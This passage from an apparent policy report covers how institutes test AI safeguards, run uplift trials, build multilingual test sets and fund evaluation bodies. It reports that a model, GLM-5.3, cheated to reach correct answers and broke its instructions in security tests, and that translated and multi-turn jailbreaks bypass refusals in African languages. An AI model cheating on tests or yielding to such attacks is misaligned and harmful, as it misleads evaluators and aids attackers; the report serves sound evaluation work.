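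Testers can learn almost nothing about a closed model's safeguards from an open model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that the open model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks but refused none of the risky tasks that SaferAI set.

### Safeguard tests by experts and native speakers

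To learn whether a closed model's safeguards work, an institute has to test that model. People can do this with a laptop and an account, and they notice things an automated judge may miss.

Suppose an institute wants to test three chatbots in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Doctors and fraud investigators write 60 requests. A chatbot should refuse half of them, while the other half sound alarming but are legitimate, such as a nurse's question about what dose of a medicine is fatal. Without the legitimate requests, a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

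Native speakers then phrase each request as a local person would, because a literal translation may sound unlike anything a real user would write. Each tester has a fixed time for each conversation and works with all three chatbots in random order, so that a skilled tester doesn't make one product look worse than the others. Finally, an expert judges whether each answer would really have helped someone do harm, without knowing which chatbot gave it.

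The test has 60 × 3 × 3 = 540 conversations. If each takes 10,000 tokens, the tokens cost about $30 at the Opus price used earlier. If four experts work for five days and six native speakers for ten, at $150 a day each, their pay comes to $12,000. Almost the whole budget therefore goes to people, and much of it can stay in the country.

One clear failure shows that a safeguard can fail, and the institute can report it privately to the developer. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works. If a chatbot refuses all 30 harmful requests in Hausa, its true failure rate could still be about 10%, and a determined criminal would spend longer on each request than the testers did. The developer can also change the safeguards the next day without telling anyone.

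The institute also has duties to its testers. It should limit how long they work with disturbing material and restrict who can read the records, particularly in biology. It should get the provider's written permission, since its requests will look like abuse.

These tests are less useful for open models, because users can remove the safeguards, but they still help a ministry that wants to use one in schools. The ministry should ask for separate results on each kind of safeguard. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but appeared harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open models.

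### Trials of whether a model helps people

A model that answers test questions correctly may still not help the people who use it. To find out whether it helps, researchers randomly assign people to use either the model or their usual sources, then compare how well the two groups do.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models help people make medical decisions. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of imaginary patients and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care the patient should seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used any source they liked. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than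 44.2%, no better than the other participants on either measure.

A health ministry that saw only the 94.9% figure would have expected a very useful product. The three models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a high score on medical questions alone wouldn't show that they are.

Trials like this need many participants. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, the number of people needed in each group is about

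n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose nurses get 40% of difficult cases right with their usual handbook. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% with a chatbot, a ministry needs about 384 nurses in each group, or almost 770 in total. Detecting a rise to 60% would take fewer than 190 in total. In the larger trial, the nurses with the chatbot might use 8 million tokens, which cost about $45 at the Opus price, while paying each nurse $10 would cost $7,700. A country with few chips but a well-organized health service could run such a trial as well as any other country.

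Trials are harder to use for dangerous abilities because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. They have to choose a harmless task that needs similar skills, then argue that the result also applies to the dangerous one. If hardly anyone succeeds with or without the model, even a trial with a few hundred participants may reveal little. Recruiting people and marking their work also takes weeks or months, so a trial will usually come too late to inform a warning before release, though it can still inform a purchase.

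### Screening many models before testing a few

Staged testing saves money when a country has many models to consider. Suppose ministries could buy any of 20 models, and a full test of one model's hacking ability costs $20,000. Testing them all would cost $400,000. If the institute first screens each model for $500 and three of them pass on to the full test, it pays

20 × $500 + 3 × $20,000 = $70,000

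The screen might reject a capable model. Suppose it is five attempts at one hard task, at $100 each, and a model gets the full test if it succeeds at least once. A model that succeeds 30% of the time with a generous token budget might succeed only 10% of the time with the screen's smaller one. It would then have a 59% chance (0.9^5) of failing all five attempts and never getting the full test.

With 29 attempts instead of five, the chance of missing the model falls to about 5%. The screen then costs $2,900 per model and the whole program costs $118,000, still less than a third of the cost of giving every model the full test. The institute could instead give the full test to two of the 17 rejected models, chosen at random, for $40,000. But if the screen had missed one capable model, this check would find it only about 12% of the time. A random check is better at revealing mistakes that extra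 attempts can't correct, such as a screen that lacks a tool the models need.

A model may be worth testing even if an earlier one with the same base did badly. According to Maier, Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. K3 was far behind the best closed models in July, but a few months later K3.1 Pro matched a leading closed model from June.

### Checking other people's evidence

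The cheapest method is to read what developers and other testers have already published. In a few days, one expert can check a developer's report for the model version, languages, tools and token budget used in the tests, and for whether the safeguards were on. These details are often missing. Of 61 published sources, 42 gave no token limit.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* is a good case to practice on. Maier describes it as mostly a list of benchmark gains, but with an unusually open section on how Moonshot tested the model's ability to attack software flaws and chose to reduce that ability before publishing the weights. Maier also warns that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out. Anyone could already check the ordinary scores by paying to use the model, but the warning is right about the reduction. A reviewer would want to know whether users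 could undo it by retraining the model, and only someone with the weights can test that.

AISI's later results show why a reviewer shouldn't rely only on the developer's account. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on the new simulated networks, though a reader of the launch post might have concluded that it was poor at hacking. The launch post and AISI's results can both be accurate, because writing an attack on one flaw is a different task from breaking into a whole network.

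Run records, which list every step a model took, are more informative than scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks in some tests and broke its instructions in others. Scores alone would count an answer obtained by cheating as a success. If a reviewer reads the records of 50 randomly chosen successes and finds no cheating, the true share of successes obtained by cheating is probably below 6%. This review takes a few days and almost no computing.

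A review can show that a developer's claim is unsupported, but it can't show what a model does in situations nobody tested, such as a conversation in siSwati.

A ministry can run such a test itself with Inspect, free software that AISI released in 2024. A test in Inspect has a set of questions, a procedure for putting them to the model and a rule for scoring the answers. The ministry could load its questions, set a token limit and run the same test on several commercial products and on an open model on its own server. Inspect saves a record of each conversation, so nurses can check the automated judge's marks and another institute can check the nurses' marks. The ministry still needs someone who can write simple Python code. Inspect has an accompanying library of ready-made tests, but for most African languages the ministry will have to supply the questions.

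## Building test sets where data are scarce

Most countries are short of two kinds of test set. The first contains questions in local languages about local clinics, laws and schools. Few of these exist because hardly anyone has paid people to write them, but a ministry can build a useful one with some nurses and a few thousand dollars. The second kind measures dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and its owners keep it secret. A good one can cost millions of dollars to build, so most countries would do better to borrow one.

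### How translation changes a question

The quickest way to get a test in a new language is to translate an English one. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests, gives examples of the errors machine translation can introduce into a single biology question. One translation turned "bi-flagellate" (having two whip-like tails) into "tvíflagella", which isn't an Icelandic word, and also got "autotroph" (an organism that makes its own food) wrong. Another left the question half translated and got "protist" (a usually single-celled organism that is not a plant, animal or fungus) wrong.

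The English question measures knowledge of biology. The badly translated Icelandic version also measures whether a model can guess the original English word, so a model that is good at both Icelandic and biology might fail it, while one that works mainly from English might pass.

Better translators could fix that question. Another question in the same study asks why Nevada gets so little rain, and a perfect Icelandic translation would still test knowledge of Nevada.

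Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* that translation errors are associated with lower scores, even after controlling for faults in the original English question and whether the model could answer it.

Translated tests are still useful for some purposes. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 models on a machine translation of MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, and on tests that local people wrote in five Nordic and Baltic languages. When the local test came from school or professional exams, up to about 94% of model pairs ranked in the same order on both tests. For a test of facts about Sweden, the figure was about 75%, where guessing would give 50%. After the researchers adjusted for each model's size and language skills, its score on the translated test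 added no significant information about how well it answered questions about Sweden.

The Swedish facts test was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, so its format may explain part of the difference. The models ranged from under 2 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, so many pairs were easy to rank. Agreement is likely to be lower when a ministry is choosing between two leading products.

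*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) reports that 28% of MMLU questions need culture-specific knowledge. It advises testers to have people correct machine translations, and warns that safety prompts can lose their meaning when translated. For example, "ice" in a request about the drug could be translated as frozen water, and a model would then lose points for giving a harmless answer.

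### Four ways to build a set

The table compares four ways to build a test set of 500 short questions. The price of human translation comes from IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages. The other figures are rough estimates.

| Method | Cost | Time | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | A few dollars | Hours | A first look at mathematics or school science | Wrong terms, foreign content |
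| Human translation | $170–270 | Weeks | Comparing languages on the same questions | Foreign content |
| Writing questions locally | About $8,000 | One to two months | Purchases, local law and medicine | Slow, and hard to compare across languages |
| Generating questions with a model | A few dollars, plus reviewers' pay | Days | Long conversations and many variations | Repeats the model's own errors |

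Machine translation looks cheapest partly because testers often skip the checking. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes a project that translated MMLU into 42 languages with Google Translate and asked volunteers to check the results. People corrected only about 20% of the texts. The project also translated questions and answers separately, so in languages like Ukrainian they don't always fit together grammatically. If only one of four answers agrees with the question in gender, a model can pick it without knowing the subject matter.

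Machine translation isn't available for some languages. About half of Namibian households speak a dialect of Oshiwambo at home, but Küpers (2026) found in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* that Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator don't offer Oshiwambo.

For *IrokoBench*, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) used human translators for 17 African languages. A coordinator for each language hired professionals and paid them only after reviewing and correcting their work. The translation took about two months. Translating 1,020 pairs of sentences cost $549.78 in South Africa and $355.86 in Nigeria, or 54 and 35 cents a pair. Clinical questions are longer, but even at five times the South African price, translating 500 of them would cost less than $1,400.

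Adelani and colleagues used MMLU questions from only five subjects, which they considered culturally neutral and easier to translate. Many African schools teach technical subjects only in English or French, so a translator may find no agreed local term. The questions in Ewe, Lingala and Wolof were translated from English into French and then into the local language. The researchers also ran an automatic check of translation quality, but found it unreliable for Lingala, Twi and Wolof because its underlying model had not been trained on them. People therefore have to check the translations in the languages with the least data.

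Local writers can start from questions people have asked. Küpers plans a 600-item translation test for two Oshiwambo dialects and takes 180 of the English source sentences from questions that Namibians sent to a WhatsApp assistant. The team removes personal details, rewords each message and uses at most three from any person. Two Namibian translators then translate the sentences without seeing any machine translation, because it could influence their wording. In medicine, *IyàwóBench* (2026) tests how well models identify which fever patients in Nigerian primary care need urgent treatment.

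Adapting a foreign test can take almost as much work as writing one. Dias lists the steps Indian researchers took before testing any models with the bias test that left out caste. They went through its question templates by hand, changing some, removing some and adding others. Annotators checked that the new templates made sense in India. The researchers then translated them into seven languages by machine, had people check the translations, and developed new ways of scoring the answers.

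A model can write thousands of questions in a day, so the review is the weak point. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examines UbuntuGuard, a safety dataset in ten African languages. Experts wrote the initial questions in English, models expanded them into policies and conversations, and software translated the results. In each language, one native speaker checked 20 pairs of texts. If a tenth of the translations were bad, a sample of 20 would contain none of the bad ones about 12% of the time.

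UbuntuGuard required a score of at least 70 on its own measure of translation quality. The Kiswahili policies scored 93.30, but the Hausa policies scored only 66.37, and UbuntuGuard released the Hausa policies anyway. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the problem was with formal documents rather than with Hausa as a whole.

### Results in African and Asian languages

IrokoBench tested 16 models in 2024 on mathematics, general knowledge and whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4o did best, averaging 59.0% in the African languages, up to 28 points below its English results. Translating the questions into English raised the score of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 27B from 37.1% to 48.0%, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 58.3% to 49.1%. A ministry should therefore test a product with the same translation step, if any, that the product will use in practice.

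*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) brings together 22 datasets in 64 African languages, and its current version includes results for models from 2024. On a smaller version with 14 African languages and seven tasks, GPT-4o averaged 85.1 in English and 66.0 in the African languages, while Gemma 2 27B, an open model, averaged 80.6 and 43.5. The gap between the two models grew from 4.5 points in English to 22.5 in the African languages. A hospital that chose the open model to keep its records local, and looked only at English scores, would have badly underestimated how much performance it was giving up in African languages.

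AfroBench tried up to five wordings of each instruction and reported the best result, so ordinary users would probably get worse results. Its coverage is also thin, since 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five of the datasets. Running the full benchmark cost about $2,500 for each of the two closed models.

These scores are old, and newer ones are hard to find. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) came out in October but covers models several generations behind, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0. It found that these models still did better on average in English than in African languages. However, Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Kiswahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Wolof was among the weakest languages.

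In 2023, researchers who translated harmful requests into Kiswahili got unsafe answers about 83% of the time. Onuoha and colleagues report that when Marx and Dunaiski repeated the test in 2026, developers had largely stopped this simple attack. Attacks spread over several messages still succeeded 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Most test sets contain only single messages, so they would not show whether a model resists these attacks. *TukaBench* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, with harmful requests in African languages, but its automated judge agreed with human raters on only 69.4% of the Hausa answers.

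The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, summarizes two exercises led from Singapore in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The first, the International Network's 2025 test of safeguards in ten languages, used more than 6,000 prompts. Safeguards against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, were consistently the weakest, and automated judges differed most from human experts in Japanese and Telugu. In the second, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. Because the participants were trying to make the models fail, this total confirms that the problem exists but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

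#### What the existing sets contain

A country should check what existing datasets contain before it relies on them. Onuoha and colleagues checked 20 datasets with material in Hausa, Kiswahili or French. One Hausa dataset is listed as having 17,150 posts, but the folder for them doesn't exist. TukaBench describes 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 have been released. Another project offers 101,014 Kiswahili posts, but they were merged from three older collections that AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset among the 20, also draws on.

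Hausa has no test data on self-harm, and neither African language has test data on self-harm or sexual content that native speakers wrote from scratch. People often speak indirectly about these subjects, so translated questions are especially likely to miss how someone would ask for help.

A language with plenty of data overall can still lack data on a particular topic. In the audit, French has no original data on political misinformation, while Kiswahili does because Kenyan researchers collected it around an election.

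### Imported medical standards

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, has 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each, such as telling the patient to go to a hospital, and a model earns points for meeting them. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Kenyan researchers Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that these criteria rest on doctors' opinions instead of the strongest clinical evidence, and may therefore reward regional habits and personal quirks. For instance, a doctor who never sees malaria might not include a criterion for testing a feverish child for it. The researchers add that HealthBench covers neglected tropical diseases thinly and can conflict with local treatment guidelines.

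To fix this, they propose tying each criterion to a dated version of a clinical guideline, giving more points where the evidence is stronger, and letting local circumstances override the general rule. They ran no models, so they can't say how much the scores would change.

A later check answers part of the criticism. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used a language model and manual checks to compare the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, with authoritative guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria (89%) and contradicted 28. They did not address most of the rest.

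The doctors' personal quirks seem to matter less than the Kenyan researchers feared. But the complaint about tropical medicine still stands, because a criterion can match one country's guideline and conflict with another's, and checking existing criteria can't reveal diseases that none of them cover.

A country may be able to keep most of an existing benchmark. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) applied HealthBench to Japan in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* and found that many of the conversations needed no change. Others had grading criteria that made no sense there, such as requiring the model to give the number of an American or Russian hotline. A health ministry could have local doctors remove or rewrite those criteria, then spend the rest of its budget on test cases for diseases the benchmark doesn't cover.

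### A budget for 500 questions

Suppose a health ministry wants 500 test questions in Kiswahili about patients at rural clinics. Each needs a reference answer and a label showing whether the patient needs urgent care or can wait. Some drafts will be unusable, so the ministry orders 600. Everyone who works on the questions earns $150 a day.

| Work | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses write 600 questions and answers, 25 a day | 24 | $3,600 |
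| Two other nurses each label all 600, 100 a day | 12 | $1,800 |
| A senior clinician settles 80 disagreements, 40 a day | 2 | $300 |
| A coordinator trains the team and edits the language | 15 | $2,250 |
| Total | 53 | $7,950 |

This comes to about $16 per finished question. Running the finished test on a model would cost far less than writing it.

The two labelling nurses must work separately, without seeing the writer's label. Suppose they answer as follows.

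| | Second nurse: urgent | Second nurse: can wait |
|---|---|---|
| First nurse: urgent | 120 | 40 |
| First nurse: can wait | 40 | 400 |

They agree on 520 of 600 questions, or 86.7%. Some of that agreement is luck, because two people who labelled at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each nurse chose "urgent" for 160 questions, or 26.7%. If they had each chosen at random at that rate, both would have said "urgent" 7.1% of the time and "can wait" 53.8% of the time, so they would have agreed 60.9% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.867 − 0.609) ÷ (1 − 0.609) ≈ 0.66, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

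The senior clinician reviews the 80 disagreements and settles 50 of them using the national guidelines. The other 30 involve patients about whom good clinicians could differ, and the ministry drops those questions because it would be unfair to mark a model wrong on them. The coordinator removes another 70 questions that are unclear or too similar to others, which leaves 500.

Kappa can mislead when one label is rare. If the nurses had agreed on "urgent" for only 20 questions and on "can wait" for 500, and still disagreed on 80, they would again agree on 86.7% of the questions, but kappa would fall to 0.26. Thellmann and colleagues had this problem when three Danish annotators judged whether questions depended on local culture. All three agreed on 84% of the questions, yet kappa was only 0.25 because nearly all the answers were "yes." A tester should therefore publish the full table of answers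 along with kappa.

A low kappa may also mean that the labels are bad. Onuoha and colleagues checked 25 language portions and found agreement figures for only six, with kappa ranging from 0.13 to 0.75. The lowest kappa came from a Kenyan project that had carefully recruited local fact-checkers and asked them to sort hostile posts into three degrees of severity. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories, which the project had designed for comparing several countries. The ministry could catch such problems early by having both nurses label 50 questions, discussing the disagreements and rewriting the instructions before they label the rest.

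Having both nurses label only a small sample could save most of the second nurse's pay. Küpers will have both translators work on just 30 items. But with a sample that small, a measured agreement of 87% could be off by about 12 percentage points.

### Contamination and private sets

Contamination happens when test questions get into a model's training text. The model may then memorize the answers, so its score no longer shows how well it would do on new questions. This can happen without cheating, because the software that collects web pages for training will also pick up tests published online.

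Suppose a model can answer 70% of new medical questions but has memorized the answers to a fifth of a public test with 10,000 questions. It gets the memorized questions right and 70% of the others, so it scores 76%. With so many questions, the margin of error is less than one point, but the score is six points too high. A private test with 500 questions has a margin of about four points and no such bias. The private test is also fairer to competing products, because one model may have memorized much more of the public test than another.

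Translating a public test doesn't remove the risk of contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test during training. The Frontier Model Forum points out that most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones, so a model that remembers the English answers may do well in Hausa too. Outsiders can rarely check for this because developers seldom publish their training data. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of 56 medical benchmarks, found that their makers had widely failed to guard against contamination.

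*Position: The Open Benchmark Paradox Must Be Resolved through Sovereign Medical Evaluation* argues that publishing a medical test makes contamination inevitable. This goes a little too far, because a new test can't have contaminated a model whose training had ended. A ministry that publishes its questions could still use them to test products already on the market, though the results for each later model would be more doubtful. The paper also notes that fixed tests fall behind as medical guidelines change, which is a problem for private tests too.

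Keeping the test questions secret costs money every year. If the ministry replaces a quarter of them annually, it needs 125 new ones, which cost $2,000 at $16 each. Paying someone to spend two days a month controlling access, keeping records and updating answers costs another $3,600. The total is $5,600 a year, so before the end of the second year the ministry will have spent more on upkeep than on building the test.

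The ministry also reveals its questions whenever it tests a closed model, because they pass through the developer's servers. It should get a written promise that the developer won't store the questions or train on them, and it should never send the correct answers. It could also reserve 100 questions for models that run on its own computers. If a product does much better on the other 400 than on new questions of the same difficulty, the 400 have probably leaked.

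A losing bidder may reasonably ask why it should trust a test it can't see. The ministry could publish 50 sample questions, its method and how often the nurses agreed with one another, and let a university inspect the remaining questions under a confidentiality agreement. The samples would also show local developers what to work on.

Küpers has chosen a cheaper arrangement that relies on trust. The Oshiwambo project will publish all 600 items but ask developers not to look at 180 of them while building their systems. Küpers expects web crawlers to eventually collect these too. For a language with no public translation test, an open set that becomes less reliable over time may still be more useful than a secret one that only a ministry can use.

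### Test sets for dangerous abilities

A test of dangerous abilities loses its value if it leaks, and the leak can also help criminals. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Axios that one serious, unpublished software flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, which would pay for six to twelve of the ministry's Kiswahili tests. Twenty flaws, enough for a small hacking test with one flaw per task, would cost $1 million to $2 million.

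A public body that buys a flaw also has to decide whether to tell the software's maker. Keeping the flaw secret may leave the body's own hospitals exposed, but if it reports the flaw, the maker will publish a repair that later models can learn from. One leading AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but the model would then be searching for ways into software that real people are using.

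A poorer institute can build its test from software flaws that became public after the model's training ended, as long as the model has no internet access during the test. These flaws are free to use, but the institute still has to build a safe copy of each vulnerable program, and it needs new flaws for each generation of models.

Specialists need to write biological and chemical tests. The Frontier Model Forum says these tests also need a comparison with what a person could find by searching the web in the same language, to show how much the model helps. An answer that is harmless in a country where the law controls access to dangerous organisms may help an attacker in a country without such controls.

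Testing in several languages adds to the security risk. According to the Forum, every translator, translation service and annotation platform that handles the questions could leak them. American export rules may also limit who can see the questions, even when institutes in two countries want to cooperate.

#### Lending a set under terms

The Forum calls for shared multilingual test sets with controlled access, but it doesn't say how lending would work. Lending would probably be safest if the owner kept the tasks on its own computers. A borrowing institute would choose the model, the language and the token budget, pay for the runs, and receive the scores with a summary of how the model behaved. Because the borrower couldn't see the tasks, it might send one vetted expert to the owner's office to read a sample and judge whether they were sound.

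The owner could instead lend a copy of the test set on a computer with no internet connection. The borrower could then run tests whenever it liked, but only on open-weight models, because testing a closed model would send the tasks to its developer. A single leak could ruin a set worth more than $1 million, so few owners would lend to an institute they didn't know well.

Either way, the agreement should say who may see the tasks, what the borrower may publish, when it must return or delete the material, and how quickly it must report a leak. It should also say how soon the owner must tell the borrower about a dangerous result. A central bank gains little from a borrowed test if it has to wait three months for permission to act on the findings.

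Borrowers can offer language expertise in return. If models refuse a harmful request less often in Hausa, an attacker anywhere can translate the request into Hausa, so Britain and the United States also need Hausa tests. For this reason, the Forum recommends covering more languages in jailbreak tests than in other tests. Few native Hausa speakers know enough chemistry or computer security to judge the answers. An institute in Nigeria could find and vet those who do, and have them write the Hausa tasks on the owner's secure computers in exchange for the results.

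## The British, American and European testing bodies

The British, American and European bodies are the most likely to lend secret test sets, but their budgets differ widely. AISI's research budget for the year that began in April 2026 is £60 million (about $80 million), according to a budget memorandum from the British science department, DSIT (2026). The American center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The EU's AI Office began with €46.5 million, less than half of AISI's initial £100 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

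| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting funds | £100 million ($135 million) | – | €46.5 million ($55 million) |
| Latest annual budget | £60 million (about $80 million) | $10 million | – |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | – | Over 140, about 40 of them in the AI safety unit |
| Can it legally demand a model? | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Head in 2026 | Interim director | Two directors gone, then an acting one | – |

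### Budgets and the size of the industry

These budgets aren't proportional to the size of each country's AI industry. The United States has most of the leading developers and most of the world's AI computing power. Yet it spends about three cents a year per resident on its testing center, while Britain spends more than a dollar.

Dias's figure of $82 million for the American institute is hard to reconcile with the Associated Press's $10 million and suspiciously close to the British budget in dollars. The center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did request another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing in March 2024, according to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the center's funding "precarious,"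 puts it at roughly a tenth of the British level, and mentions reports that NIST's offices are "crumbling."

Britain's lead is no longer growing. AISI's research budget fell by £9 million (13%) this year, in line with the government's 2025 spending plan. DSIT (2026), in its annual report for 2025 to 2026, puts the institute's share of the research budget for the four years to March 2030 at £240 million, or £60 million a year with no increase for inflation. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, the final year's £60 million will buy about 7% less than the first year's.

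Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of testing each year's best models has been rising much faster than that. If this continues, AISI will have to run fewer tests on each model, use cheaper methods or take money from its other research.

### Hiring

British government departments must normally advertise their jobs and choose staff through fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI asked for an exception, which the Civil Service Commission, the regulator of civil service hiring, can grant when the needs of the service justify it. The people AISI wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

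The commission gave AISI "Class Approvals," which let the institute appoint a small number of people to certain kinds of post without open competition. AISI had to put each candidate through several technical and behavioral interviews and report regularly on whom it had hired. When the early appointments went well, the commission raised the limit. It publishes the senior appointments and has since offered similar terms to other public bodies.

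A drawback of the exceptions is that the appointments are often temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing whom AISI appointed in April 2025 for 24 months. If nobody extends that term, the institute will need a new head of testing in spring 2027.

The special rules speed up hiring but don't make the pay competitive. AISI has attracted top technical staff despite paying less than private companies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* describes an advertisement for the senior official who oversees AISI and much of the government's other AI policy. Even that job, which involves leading about 500 people, pays £174,000.

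On its recruitment pages, the AI Security Institute (AISI) also promises priority access to top models, plenty of computing power and colleagues who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister. The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and has more than 100 now.

A poorer country could copy the hiring rules at almost no cost, but it would be much harder to match the attractions, especially early access to unreleased models.

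The EU had more trouble finding staff than Britain or the United States. Within three months of its founding, the British institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*. In a similar time, the American institute had hired the well-known researcher Paul Christiano to lead its safety work. The EU's AI Office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after its setup began.

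Money doesn't fully explain this gap. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, told Transformer that the institute's freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy let it act like one of the "great startups within government." The EU office, which hires more slowly, lost at least two staff members to AISI in 2025.

The EU office has since grown, though reports of its size differ. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the whole office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that on July 31 the office was adding 38 people to monitor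 AI companies. The 38 may be mostly people already counted, because the New York Times still put the safety unit at only about 40 in late September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

More hiring may follow, but not all of it will be for testing. The office planned to add 53 staff to centralize enforcement and manage a program for companies to try out AI systems under supervision, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. Eight think tanks want the Commission to expand the 36-person team to 160 by 2030, as AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports. The team would then be larger than AISI's current technical staff, though it also has to enforce a law.

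### Salaries and computing

None of the three bodies has published how much it spends on people and how much on computing, but AISI's spending on technical staff can be roughly estimated. If each of its 100 technical staff costs £150,000 a year, including pension and office space, together they would cost £15 million, a quarter of the research budget.

AISI has tested more than 30 models since late 2023, or about a dozen a year. The large agent suite priced earlier costs up to $84,000 per model. If AISI ran ten suites of that size on each model, the yearly bill would be

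12 × 10 × $84,000 ≈ $10 million

or about £7.5 million. With caching, at about $20,000 a suite, it would be less than £2 million. The technical staff would therefore cost between two and eight times as much as the tokens.

More than half the budget is still unexplained. Some of it pays for policy and operations staff, grants to outside researchers and secure test environments, and some must pay for computing used in research rather than in testing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its computing resources only as "substantial." People probably cost more than computing when AISI runs a test, but we can't tell from the published figures whether that is true of the institute as a whole.

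By the same estimate, running tests in a poorer country can cost more than employing the engineers. Ten engineers at $30,000 a year cost $300,000. Running a single agent suite on each of a dozen models would cost about $1 million without caching and $240,000 with it. Salaries are lower in Nairobi than in London, but tokens cost the same. A small institute therefore has more to gain than AISI from caching, short tests and cheap models.

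The American center's budget also limits its staff. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for tokens or outside contracts. The center can also draw on NIST and other agencies, which a new institute in a small country couldn't do.

### What the money bought

AISI has the longest public record of the three. It has tested more than 30 models, signed access agreements with the major developers, and published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which tracks how models' abilities have changed over several years. For example, models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the news site DIGIT. In 2025 a model completed for the first time an expert-level task that might require ten years of experience. The length of some hacking tasks that models can complete unaided has been doubling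 about every eight months.

Other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, already use AISI's Inspect software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

The number of models tested is weak evidence that the tests made them safer. Better evidence would be a list of the faults AISI found before release and what the developers did about them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but that count doesn't show how many were fixed.

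AISI's work is mostly about security. Kyle (2025), writing as science minister in *Letter AI Security Institute*, said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

CAISI did useful work with much less money than AISI. Its comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models and its joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI gave other governments evidence about two important open models. The Federation of American Scientists says CAISI has "consistently produced rigorous model evaluations" despite poor funding. The federation wants a larger center, so it has a reason to praise the existing one, but the two tests support its view. An institute may not need AISI's budget to produce a good evaluation, though it would need a budget that large to cover every important model and danger.

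#### Buying tests from outside

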